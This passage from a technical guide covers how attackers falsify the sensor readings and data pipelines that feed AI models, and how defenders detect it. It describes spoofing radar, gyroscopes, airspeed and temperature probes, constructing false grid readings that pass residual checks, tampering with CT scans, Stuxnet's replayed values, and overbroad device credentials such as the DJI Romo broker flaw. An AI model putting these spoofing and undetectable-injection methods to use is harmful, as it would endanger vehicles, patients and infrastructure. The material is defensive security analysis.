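A car radar transmits a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily, and compares each reflection with the wave it is sending at that moment. Reflections from more distant objects arrive later, so the difference in frequency is larger. If the frequency rises at a rate *S* and the difference is *f*, the distance to a stationary object is *R* = *c* × *f*/(2 × *S*), where *c* is the speed of light. Khan and colleagues explain that the radar obtains both distance and speed from this comparison.

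An attacker who transmits a similar wave with a different lag can make an object appear at a false distance. The object also needs a believable speed to be convincing. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes one system that fakes distance and speed at once and another that fakes distance with inexpensive hardware.

The survey also cites road tests on a Tesla Model S and a Lincoln MKZ. The Lincoln tests covered five scenarios, including emergency braking, lane changes and cruise control. The survey presents these tests as evidence that the attacks are feasible, which is a weaker finding than a success rate measured over repeated runs.

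### Motion sensors

In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to disturb the gyroscope in a gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps a drone's camera steady. A gyroscope measures rotation, so the disturbance made the gimbal correct for rotation that hadn't happened and swing the camera away. The tracking software then usually switched from the person it was following to somebody nearby, and sometimes lost track of everyone.

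The attack disrupted tracking in 95.5% of physical trials, but this average comes mostly from bench tests. In flight, it disrupted a commercial drone's built-in tracking 80% of the time and switched the target 60% of the time. Li and colleagues attached the sound source to the gimbal for those flights. A loudspeaker also worked without touching the drone, but only on the bench and from about 10 centimetres away. Li and colleagues cite earlier sound attacks from as far as 7.6 metres and suggest that specialised emitters could reach much further.

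More advanced tracking software didn't solve the problem. In simulation, programs that recognise a target's appearance switched to the wrong target more often than some simpler programs, which tended to lose the target instead. Doubling the camera's frame rate helped because the view moved less between frames.

Disturbing a drone is much easier than steering it. Gao (2022) notes that a false signal on one axis also affects the others, so an attacker trying to turn a drone may tip it over instead. Han and Kim, in *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, steered drones into a chosen area 85% of the time, but this is an upper limit because they assumed that the attacker could inject precise gyroscope errors. The paper also shows why gyroscopes deserve particular attention, since the drone's software took about 2.5 seconds to start correcting a false rotation but only 0.14 seconds for a false acceleration.

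### Airspeed and pressure sensors

Fixed-wing drones must measure their airspeed because they stall if they fly too slowly. Many use a pitot tube, which compares the pressure of the oncoming air with the pressure around the aircraft. Others measure how quickly the air cools a hot wire. In *Cyber-Physical Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Systems*, Al Faruque reports that sound at a resonant frequency can disturb both types of sensor. A falsely high reading could make the autopilot reduce power until the aircraft stalls.

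The demonstration connected a real airspeed sensor to a simulated aircraft, and the loudspeaker had to be within a few centimetres of the sensor. Someone on the ground would be unlikely to manage this with a drone in flight, but a device hidden on the aircraft might. Ice and dirt are more common threats to pitot tubes. *Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback* (2025) estimates airspeed from the propeller instead, which provides a check against both problems.

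Buildings use similar pressure sensors. Al Faruque describes older work on hospital isolation rooms, where low pressure keeps germs from escaping. The researchers hid a resonant tone in music and demonstrated the attack with a mobile phone. Placing a loudspeaker near a fixed sensor is much easier than keeping one beside a flying drone.

### Temperature probes and microphones

Lidars contain temperature sensors that warn of overheating. Jin and colleagues found that radio interference could disturb these sensors and make the lidar falsely detect a fault, after which it could stop producing usable points. Interference with the part that monitors the motor shut some lidars down until someone restarted them. Designers who add a self-check should therefore consider what happens if an attacker triggers it.

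These results show that interference can reach a temperature sensor inside a shielded commercial product, but not that an attacker can make the sensor report a chosen temperature. An attacker would need that control to pass off warm groceries as cold.

Microphones are easier to control through rectification, because the distorted signal can carry speech. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (2019) injected "OK Google" commands into a smartphone and tested how easily commercial converters turn such signals into usable sound. That demonstration is old, but the robot arm in *Phantom Menace* was also vulnerable to ultrasonic commands. An attacker within earshot could shout commands instead, so a robot that obeys spoken commands also needs a way to decide whose commands to follow.

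### Defences and their costs

Most defences target one mechanism. In 2022, *Sensor Security* described almost all of them as ad hoc.

**Shielding.** Jang (2023) argues that inexpensive plastic can stop sound attacks on drones. Jeong (2023) warns that mechanical shielding can cause overheating. Both can be right because a small cover over one chip traps less heat than a sealed box around the whole controller. Metal blocks radio interference better than plastic does, but it adds weight and can weaken the drone's own radio link. Jin and colleagues' attacks got past the shielding in commercial lidars, so passing a standard interference test doesn't prove that a sensor can resist an attack.

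**Filtering.** An electronic filter can remove signals that change faster than the real quantity could. It must come before the amplifier to prevent rectification, and before the converter to prevent false slow signals. Software can't reliably remove the disturbance later, because by then it may look like an ordinary reading. Filters are cheap, but they delay the signal, which matters more for a gyroscope than for a temperature probe.

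Two motion sensors with different resonant frequencies are harder to attack with sound, because a tone that shakes one may not affect the other. Jang notes that attackers have to tailor the sound to each sensor model. A second sensor of the same model adds little protection, since the same tone is likely to affect both. An attacker could still play two tones, but would need to know both models and get enough sound to each sensor.

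**Randomised sampling.** A converter that samples at irregular moments turns a fast vibration into noise instead of a steady false reading. Jeong warns that this makes it easier for an attacker to disable a drone, even though it makes false readings harder to control. Randomised sampling suits a machine that can stop safely better than one that has to stay in the air.

Randomised lidar pulses have a similar limitation, since they stop synchronised injection but not floods. More complex fingerprints might resist Sato and colleagues' adaptive attack, but the extra pulses emit more laser light, which could harm people's eyes. Making each pulse weaker to compensate reduces the lidar's range.

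**Active checks.** A lidar, radar or ultrasonic sensor can occasionally skip a transmission and check whether an echo still arrives. If one does, it may come from an attacker. Sunlight and other vehicles' sensors can also cause stray echoes, so the software should raise an alarm only if they repeat. Skipping one pulse in 100 loses about 1% of the measurements.

An attacker can defeat this check by stopping whenever the sensor does, unless the sensor measures quickly enough to record the delay before the false signal stops. Sato and colleagues' adaptive attack starts only after its equipment detects the lidar's light, so it would probably send nothing if the lidar skipped a whole scan. Skipping random pulses within a scan should expose the attack, because it keeps sending light between the lidar's pulses. The check can't detect a mirror or a simple relay, since neither sends anything back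 until the sensor transmits.

### A warm load that reads as cold

Suppose the groceries in the delivery robot have warmed to 11 °C, but the model receives a reading of 4 °C and so does not shorten the route. The probe's circuit sends a small current through the sensing element and measures the resulting voltage. Radio interference in the wire could shift that voltage by the equivalent of seven degrees. Someone who loads the box could produce the same reading by resting an ice pack against the probe.

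The table shows whether each check would reveal the problem.

| Check | Sudden interference | Gradual interference | Ice pack on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading is within the normal range | No | No | No |
| The reading changes no faster than food can | Yes | No | Only if someone adds it later |
| An identical probe beside the first agrees | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| The voltage disappears when the circuit cuts the current | Usually | Usually | No |
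| A different type of sensor elsewhere in the box agrees | Usually | Usually | Usually |

Groceries can't cool by seven degrees in a second, so a sudden drop is suspicious. But a patient attacker could start while the groceries are still at 4 °C and increase the interference as they warm. The reading would then stay at 4 °C and look normal to the operator.

Briefly cutting the current works in both cases. Without current, the sensing element produces no voltage, so any voltage that remains must come from somewhere else. The circuit should cut the current at random moments so that the attacker can't pause the interference in time. The check needs only a switch and some software, and missing an occasional reading does no harm because food warms slowly.

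The ice pack passes this electrical test because the probe really is cold, and an identical probe beside it would be just as cold. A different type of sensor at the other end of the box would give a different reading. It would also catch a probe that has failed or come loose, which is probably more common than either attack.

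## Protecting readings on their way to the model

Even if the delivery robot's temperature probe correctly reports 11 °C, an attacker who controls a program or computer between the probe and the model could change, delay or drop that reading, or replay an older one.

### Where a reading can change

| Place | What it does | What an attacker there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or factory bus | Carries messages between sensors, controllers and motors over shared wires | Send readings in another device's name, or crowd out real ones |
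| Robot messaging software | Passes readings between programs on the robot | Publish a false reading that other programs accept |
| Gateway | Collects readings from local devices and forwards them | Change, delay or drop anything that passes through |
| Message broker | Receives readings on a server and distributes them to other programs | Replay old readings, or withhold new ones from one program |
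| Database | Stores readings for later use | Rewrite the history that the model compares new readings with |
| Preprocessing code | Converts units, resizes images and fills gaps | Change one setting and make every reading wrong |

In many vehicles, devices send messages to each other over shared wires called a CAN bus. In basic CAN, each message is labeled with the type of data it carries but not with its sender. Any device on the bus can therefore send a wheel speed, and the others can't tell whether it came from the wheel sensor.

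Robot messaging software can also leave sensor data unprotected. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that programs on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, exchange camera, sound and lidar data without encryption, so anyone on the robot's local network could listen in. The researchers show that protection is weak, but they don't report altering the readings.

Preprocessing code needs particular care because one small change affects every later reading. If the robot's software adds a fixed correction to the probe's readings, an attacker who lowers that correction by seven degrees makes a reading of 11 °C appear as 4 °C.

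An attacker can do harm by delaying readings without changing them. If an attacker holds back every position by five seconds, the messages still arrive at the normal rate, but when the robot is moving at 4 mph, the model plans from a position about 9 metres behind it. Dropping readings can also mislead the model if the software fills gaps with the last known value. An attacker who drops every temperature above 5 °C would then make a warming box look steadily cold.

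### False readings that agree with each other

Grid operators check their meter readings for consistency, much as a GNSS receiver checks its satellite signals. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed how an attacker can add errors of any size to the readings without failing such a check.

A grid operator has *m* meter readings, *z*, and wants to know *n* quantities, *x*, that describe the state of the grid. In a linear model,

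*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where each row of the matrix *H* gives the relationship between one meter and the unknown quantities, and *e* contains ordinary measurement errors. The operator computes the estimate that best fits all the readings,

*x̂* = (*HᵀWH*)⁻¹*HᵀWz*,

where *W* gives more weight to more accurate meters. The residual is *z* − *Hx̂*, and the operator raises an alarm if its overall size, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, exceeds a limit *τ*.

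Suppose an attacker adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any error the attacker wants to introduce. The new estimate is

(*HᵀWH*)⁻¹*HᵀW*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*,

because (*HᵀWH*)⁻¹*HᵀWH* cancels to 1. The new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

which is exactly what it was before. The estimate has moved by *c*, and the check gives the same result.

In a simple example with three equally accurate meters, two measure separate flows and the third measures their sum, so the rows of *H* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

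| Readings | Estimated flows | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 10 and 20 | 0 |
| 15, 20, 30 | 13.3 and 18.3 | 2.9 |
| 15, 20, 35 | 15 and 20 | 0 |
| 15, 15, 30 | 15 and 15 | 0 |

Changing only the first reading leaves a discrepancy of 5, which the estimate spreads equally over the three meters. Each reading then differs from its estimated value by 5/3, and the size of the residual is 5/√3, or about 2.9. The operator can tell that something is wrong but not which reading is wrong. If the attacker also raises the third reading by 5, the discrepancy disappears.

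Protecting only the sum meter doesn't help, because the attacker can add 5 to one flow reading and subtract 5 from the other. Protecting both flow meters works, because any change to the sum reading then produces a residual. Protecting the sum meter and one flow meter would work equally well, since the operator could find the other flow by subtraction.

The same reasoning applies to larger systems. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always find a change that doesn't affect the residual. To rule this out, a defender has to protect at least *n* meters, chosen so that their readings are enough to determine the whole state. On a simulated grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only 10 meters to put a chosen error into one quantity, while full protection would require securing about 300. *Graph-based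 Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) explains that the structure of *H* sometimes lets an attacker succeed with very few meters.

An attacker can also exploit the errors that the check has to tolerate. Suppose each meter in the example has an ordinary error with a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is set at about 3.3 to give one false alarm in 1,000 checks. An attacker who changed only the first reading, from 10 to 15, would then pass the check about two times in three.

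The proof assumes a linear system and an attacker who knows *H* and can alter the necessary meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledge that these conditions are hard to meet. Maintenance and faults often change a grid's layout, companies guard information about the layout, and many meters are inside protected substations. An experienced operator may also notice something wrong. The linear model becomes less accurate for large grids, which may limit the effect of an attack based on it.

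A nonlinear system makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. If the readings follow *h*(*x*), the attacker can still leave the residual unchanged by adding *h*(*x̂* + *c*) − *h*(*x̂*), but must know the current estimate, *x̂*. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) cites later attacks on nonlinear models, including some by attackers with incomplete knowledge of the network. Researchers also developed defenses soon after an early version of the proof appeared in 2009. Bobba and colleagues worked out the minimum number of meters to protect, and Kosut and colleagues identified suspicious grid states using knowledge of which states are likely.

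The risk to the delivery robot depends on how many of its readings one intruder can reach. If the satellite position and the wheel counts pass through the same messaging software, someone who controls that software can change both so that they still agree. A third sensor on the same route doesn't prevent this, because the intruder can change its readings too.

### Altered medical scans

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence of how altered data affects models and the people who check them. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained an AI model to add signs of lung cancer to CT scans or remove them. The model redraws a small cube of the scan and blends it into the surrounding tissue, so nearly all of the patient's scan is unchanged.

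With a hospital's permission, the researchers spent 30 seconds installing a small computer between a CT scanner and the hospital network. They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The scanner had sent them twice, once without encryption and once over a supposedly encrypted connection that left the contents readable. The software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that encrypting this traffic was "not common practice".

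Mirsky and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice the changes, using 80 scans from a public collection. They added cancer to 30 scans, removed it from 30 and left 20 alone. Three radiologists who didn't know about the attack then read all 80. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added cancer, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans where it had been removed. They made only one mistake on the untouched scans. An award-winning screening model did about as poorly, finding cancer in all 30 scans with false tumours and missing it in 26 of the 30 with real tumours removed.

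The paper gives the success rate for removing cancers as 94% in one place and 95.8% in another, but the patient counts work out at 90%. Its figures for a second trial, which used only 20 scans, also vary. After learning about the attack, the radiologists still accepted false cancers 60% to 70% of the time and missed cancers that had been removed 87% to 90% of the time.

The AI model made the attack more effective. When the researchers pasted real tumours into healthy scans without it, one radiologist identified all 10 fakes but also rejected three of 10 genuine scans.

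Later studies report mixed results on detection. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes M3DSynth, a set of 8,577 altered lung images that misled automated diagnosis. Detectors trained on such images could locate the changes and kept some of this ability on images that differed from their training images.

Radiologists find it difficult to spot fake X-rays. In a study described in RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), 17 radiologists looked at real X-rays and ones that AI had generated from scratch. Only 41% noticed the fakes without a warning. Once they knew some images were fake, their average accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. A radiologist who was 75% accurate on both real and fake images would wrongly reject about 250 real scans when checking 1,000 that included one fake. Checking where a scan came from is more practical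 than asking doctors to judge whether it looks real.

Many hospitals and clinics still leave this route unprotected. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, scanned the internet for medical image servers. After filtering out decoys and other false results, they found 3,979 that used no encryption and accepted connections without checking who was connecting. About half showed no sign of maintenance over five months. The researchers measured exposure and did not look for tampering. Other hospital data has similar weaknesses. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) cites a 2018 demonstration in which researchers read and altered messages between hospital systems.

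### False readings in industrial plants

Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, fed false readings to the plant's control program and its operators. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attacks found in its code. The earlier one raised the gas pressure inside centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Before this attack began, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values. It then played them in a loop to the control program, which passed them on to the operators' screens.

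Separate pressure controllers could still have opened valves to release the gas. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet changed the controllers' calibration so that they treated any pressure as normal. This is the kind of preprocessing change described above, made inside an industrial controller.

The later attack changed the speed of the centrifuges. It didn't replay recorded values, although many accounts claim it did. It suspended the normal control program, so any screen that read the controller's memory would have kept showing the last normal speed. This would have looked right because the centrifuges normally ran at a constant speed.

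It is uncertain how much damage Stuxnet did. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than the usual failure rate would explain, and gives Stuxnet as a possible cause. Langner notes that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had other causes and that nobody outside the plant knows how many controllers were infected.

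Encrypting the plant's network would not have stopped the replay, because Stuxnet was inside the controller that produced the data. A separate computer could have looked for repetition. Real pressure readings vary slightly and constantly, so the same 21 seconds of values repeating would be suspicious. An attacker could defeat that check by adding a little random variation to the recording.

More recent attackers have needed much less skill. According to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to industrial controllers that US organisations had left open to the internet. They altered data on operators' screens and disabled alarm and shutdown logic, which let equipment enter unsafe conditions without warning. The targets included water, energy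 and local government systems, and some victims suffered disruption and financial losses.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* describes three Canadian cases from 2025 with different effects. Tampering with pressure values at a water facility reduced service to the community, and tampering with a fuel tank gauge set off false alarms. In the third case, someone manipulated temperature and humidity levels in a grain-drying silo, which could have created a safety hazard. It is unclear from the descriptions whether the attackers changed the measurements or the target settings. An investigator needs to know which, because a false measurement can make a correctly configured machine do the wrong thing.

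### Encryption and authentication

Encryption hides a reading from anyone without the key, but it doesn't always stop them from changing it. Some ciphers combine each bit of the message with a secret bit, so flipping an encrypted bit flips the same bit after decryption. In binary, 11 is 1011 and 4 is 0100. An attacker who correctly guesses that an encrypted temperature is 11 can change it to 4 by flipping all four bits, without the key.

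An authentication code lets the receiver detect whether a reading was changed on its way to the model. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed the message, the tags won't match. Current versions of TLS, the standard that protects web traffic, encrypt and authenticate data together.

The robot also has to check that it is connected to the right server. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the Unitree G1's video-streaming software used TLS but had its certificate check switched off. An attacker on the network can therefore pose as the server and receive the robot's data over an encrypted connection. If the real server doesn't check the robot's identity either, the attacker can alter the data and forward it to that server.

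TLS protects one connection at a time. A gateway or broker normally decrypts the readings on arrival and encrypts them again before sending them on. Anyone who controls the gateway or broker can change the readings while they are decrypted.

### Signing at the sensor

A digital signature can protect a reading across all of those connections. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but can't produce a new one. This is an advantage over authentication codes, because anyone who can check a code can also forge one.

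For the robot's temperature probe, the process could work like this:

1. The converter outputs a reading of 11.0 °C.
2. A chip next to it adds the probe's identity, a counter and the time.
3. The chip signs all four values with its private key.
4. The robot's software, the broker and the database pass on the message and its signature unchanged.
5. The server checks the signature with the public key just before preprocessing the reading for the model.

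If somebody changes 11.0 to 4.0 between the third and fifth steps, the signature no longer matches and the server rejects the message.

The fourth step is harder for images, because software often compresses or resizes them along the way, and even a harmless change breaks the signature. The server can check the original image and resize it afterwards, which uses more bandwidth. Alternatively, the program that resizes the image can add its own signature, but then the server has to trust that program as well as the camera. Data is unprotected after the last check, so engineers should keep the code that handles it after that point short and restrict who can change it.

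Signing small readings adds noticeable overhead. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, so signing one temperature reading every second adds about 5.5 MB a day. Signing a batch once a minute cuts this to about 92 kB, but the server may have to wait a minute to check a reading. That delay is acceptable when monitoring the temperature of groceries, but it is far too long for wheel speed readings.

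Many inexpensive sensors have no chip that can sign their readings. The nearest place to sign them is the circuit board that receives them, which leaves the wire between the sensor and the board unprotected.

The meter example can help a defender decide which sensors to upgrade first. Signing the readings from both flow meters prevents the cancelling attack, but signing only the sum meter's readings does not.

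A standard for signing data helps only if people use it. The format for medical scans already allowed digital signatures in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital use them. They recommended that scanners sign every scan. Hospitals would also have to make sure that radiologists' viewing software checks the signatures.

### Replayed, late and missing readings

A signature stays valid when someone copies it, so an attacker can record a signed reading of 4 °C in the morning and send it again in the afternoon.

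A counter prevents an attacker from replaying old messages. The probe numbers each message, adding 1 each time, and the server accepts a message only if its number is higher than that of the last one it accepted. The chip has to keep the counter's value when the battery runs out, or the count will restart at zero. The counter must also be large enough not to run out of numbers while the probe is in use. At one message a second, a 16-bit counter returns to zero after about 18 hours, and old messages could then become acceptable again. A 32-bit counter lasts 136 years at the same rate.

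The server can detect dropped messages from gaps in the message numbering, provided a later message arrives. If the attacker blocks every message, the server has to detect the loss by setting a deadline for the next one.

Counters don't reveal a delay, because an attacker can hold every message for ten minutes and release them in order. A signed timestamp lets the server reject anything older than, say, two seconds, as long as the robot's and server's clocks are both right. An attacker who spoofs the robot's satellite time so that its clock runs an hour ahead can store the signed readings and deliver them an hour later, when they will look fresh.

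The server can avoid relying on the robot's clock by sending the probe an unpredictable number to include in its next signed message. A reply containing that number must be newer than the request. Each check takes a network round trip, which is reasonable before unlocking the lid but impractical for every wheel reading.

### Keeping the signing key safe

Anyone who copies a device's private key can use it to sign false readings. The key should therefore stay inside a chip that can sign with it but not export it, and every device should have a different key. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the Unitree G1 protected its configuration files with one key shared by the whole fleet, so anyone who extracted it from one robot could decrypt the files of all the others. The lead researcher's company sells robot security tools, so it has an interest in finding faults, but the researchers also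 called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

A secure chip doesn't protect readings if it signs whatever the robot's main computer sends it. Malicious software on that computer can't steal the key, but it can send the chip a false reading, such as 4 °C, to sign. To prevent this, the chip has to receive the reading directly from the sensor's converter. The permissions attached to a stolen credential determine what else someone could do with it.

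### Sending data out one way

A data diode is a hardware device that lets an industrial plant send readings to an AI system without letting that system send anything back. It has a light source on the plant's side and a light detector on the other, with no path in the opposite direction. A firewall can enforce a similar rule in software, but a mistake in its settings can let traffic into the plant.

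The 2025 joint government guidance favours this general approach of pushing data out of the plant. If a diode is the plant's only outside connection, an attacker who takes over the cloud service can't reach the controllers from there. The attackers in the FBI's cases reached the controllers directly from the internet, and this arrangement would have closed that route.

A data diode carries data only one way, so the receiver can't ask for a lost message again. The plant can send each message twice, and the receiver can use the counters to discard duplicates and find gaps. The readings still need signatures, because the diode also carries false data, and someone in the cloud could change the readings after they arrive.

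A diode suits a model that advises an operator, but not one that controls equipment from outside.

### A camera that signed a false image

A valid signature on the robot's temperature reading shows that the probe's key signed the number 11.0 and, if the clock was right, when it was signed. The signature is calculated from the reading, whether or not the reading matches the groceries' actual temperature, so a probe chilled by an ice pack would produce an equally valid signature for 4.0.

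Nikon's Z6III camera showed that a device can also sign a false record of what it measured. In 2025 Nikon added a feature that signs photographs under C2PA, a standard for recording where an image came from, so that people could confirm the photographs were authentic. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that a photographer, Adam Horshack, soon got the camera to sign an image that it had no meaningful part in capturing.

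The weakness was in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. The mode accepted a picture from a camera that had no signing feature, and the Z6III then signed the result as its own. Horshack later used the same mode to obtain a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He did not have to break the cryptography, because the camera signed data from a source it should not have trusted. A secure chip would have the same weakness if it accepted readings from the robot's main computer.

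Nikon paused the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports. The false signatures didn't stop immediately, because cameras already set up for signing continued to sign until they next connected to Nikon's online service, as heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains. The public tools for checking images didn't look for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the falsely signed images. A robot company can make its own server reject a revoked key at once, but only if it has recorded which key belongs to which sensor.

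## Limiting what a device credential can do

A server can use a valid signature or certificate to identify which device's key a message came from. It also has to check what the holder of that key may do, and several robot makers have got this wrong. If the delivery robot's credential also works for the rest of the fleet, someone who steals it can report false temperatures for every robot or open every lid.

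### Four kinds of credential

A password is a secret that a person or device sends to prove its identity. A shared key is a secret number built into many devices, which use it to encrypt messages or recognise each other. A device certificate links one device's name to a public key, and the device proves its identity by signing with the matching private key, which it never sends. A token is a string of characters that a server issues after checking another credential. Whoever presents the token gets access until it expires.

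| Credential | Where the secret is | Common way to lose it | Whom a thief can impersonate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | On the device, with a scrambled copy on the server | Nobody changes the factory setting | Every device with the same password |
| Shared key | In every device, and sometimes in the phone app | Someone extracts it from one device | Every device |
| Device certificate | The private key is on one device | Someone copies the key from unprotected storage | One device |
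| Short-lived token | In the memory of a device or app | Malicious software or a log file copies it | One device or user, until the token expires |

The last column assumes that the server limits each credential properly.

Built-in passwords are a problem even when they protect a minor function. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78251* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes a file service that accepts the same built-in login on several DJI drone models. Someone on the drone's internal network can log in and fill the storage, which stops the drone from recording its flights. A factory reset doesn't fix this because it doesn't delete the uploaded files.

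Developers can also publish a secret by accident. In 2017 the researcher Kevin Finisterre found that DJI developers had left private cloud keys in public code, according to DroneXL (2026). The keys gave access to customers' flight logs and passport scans. A company that exposes a key has to replace it, not just delete it from the public code, because other people may already have copied it.

The damage from a break-in at a server depends on what the server stores. An intruder can immediately use stolen shared keys to impersonate devices, but can't do this with public keys. The server that issues certificates or tokens is the most valuable target, because anyone who controls it can create a valid credential for any device.

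### Identity and authorisation

Authentication establishes who sent a request, and authorisation determines what the sender may do. The delivery company's server might correctly establish that a message comes from robot 17 and still let robot 17 unlock robot 18.

The Shark vacuums described earlier had this fault. Each vacuum had a genuine certificate, but the manufacturer, SharkNinja, had not restricted the certificate to the vacuum that carried it. A penetration tester quoted in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) called it "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

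Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that the researcher watched one Amazon cloud region for 24 hours and saw 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of the machines with those numbers, 673,816 replied to a test message. These figures are counts of machines that may have been within an attacker's reach and do not measure actual attacks.

### False readings and false requests

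Someone who steals a robot's credential can submit false readings or, if the credential allows it, request actions. The server is better placed than the model to detect false readings and unauthorized requests.

The model can't recognise a false reading if the thief sends numbers that the robot could plausibly have sent. Let *m* be the content of a message. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it came from a thief are

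P(thief | *m*) / P(robot | *m*) = [P(*m* | thief) / P(*m* | robot)] × [P(thief) / P(robot)].

If the thief copies the robot's usual pattern of readings, either sender is equally likely to send *m*. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so the message doesn't change the odds. A better model can help detect only a careless thief, whose readings jump or contradict each other.

Normally, the model sends a request to open the lid, and the server passes it to the lock. Someone with a credential that allows lock commands can send them without going through the model. Even if the system sends every request back through the model for review, a thief's request to open robot 17's lid contains the same words as a genuine one.

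The server has some evidence that the model lacks. If a thief uses a stolen credential while the real robot is still running, the server may receive two connections under one identity at the same time, perhaps from different countries. That is a good reason to raise an alarm, but a thief can avoid the alarm by first jamming or switching off the real robot.

### The DJI Romo vacuums

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and to build a control app. The app logged in with a token he had extracted from his own vacuum. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reports that roughly 7,000 vacuums around the world then responded to him as if he owned them.

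The vacuums exchanged messages through a broker, which sorts them into channels called topics. Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) explains that each vacuum should have access only to its own topics. DJI's broker checked that a token was valid but did not restrict which topics its holder could read, so the holder could request messages from every device on the broker at once.

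Azdoufal demonstrated his access to a reporter from The Verge. In nine minutes, his laptop in Barcelona listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages. He had access to over 10,000 devices, including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers. The reporter wondered whether the AI assistant had made the robots up, so he gave Azdoufal the serial number of a vacuum that a colleague had been reviewing. Azdoufal correctly reported that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and produced an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

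By the time of the demonstration, Azdoufal could no longer drive the colleague's vacuum or use its camera and microphone, because DJI had restricted that access. He says he could do so earlier and had tested it with a friend. The next morning, his app could not reach any vacuums, including his own.

DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January and fixed it with updates on 8 and 10 February that required no action from owners. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it before he did. About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI told The Verge that it had resolved the problem the previous week. It later said that the first update had not reached all its servers. A company that changes permissions therefore has to test every server that enforces them before announcing a fix.

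DJI called unauthorised viewing of live video a "theoretical potential" and said that actual cases were extremely rare. It attributed nearly all the activity to researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". "Theoretical" understates the problem, since a French technology executive told The Verge that he had used a version of Azdoufal's app to watch his own Romo's camera feed before pairing the vacuum with his account. DJI later said in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it had found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data, but outsiders can't check this without its server logs.

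DJI also said that its vacuums had always encrypted their connections with TLS. DroneXL called this true but irrelevant, because the broker decrypted the messages and passed them to any client with a valid token.

Azdoufal said the February updates did not fix other flaws. One let owners watch their own vacuum's video without its security PIN, and The Verge withheld the details of another because it was so serious. Tom's Hardware reports that Azdoufal later received a $30,000 reward.

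The AI assistant made the protocol easier to understand, but DJI exposed the other vacuums by not limiting what a device credential could do. Lichtenberg (2026) argues in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that such tools let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws. This case supports that argument, since Azdoufal is not a security professional. Manufacturers can no longer expect an undocumented protocol to keep curious customers out.

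Security certification did not prevent the problem either. The Romo had passed several assessments in 2025, including one under the European standard ETSI EN 303 645. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* says this one covered the elimination of default passwords and the security of software updates. A vacuum can meet both requirements while the server gives its owner access to everyone else's vacuums. A 2026 penetration test of a Romo model and its app found no serious flaws, but DJI's summary doesn't say whether the testers examined the broker.

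DJI now says it uses end-to-end encryption and requires the owner's explicit consent for remote viewing. For the Romo 2, it also planned a mode that disconnects the app from the internet, according to Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy*. This keeps video off the company's servers, but a delivery robot that depends on a model in a data centre can't work without a connection.

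### Shared keys in walking robots

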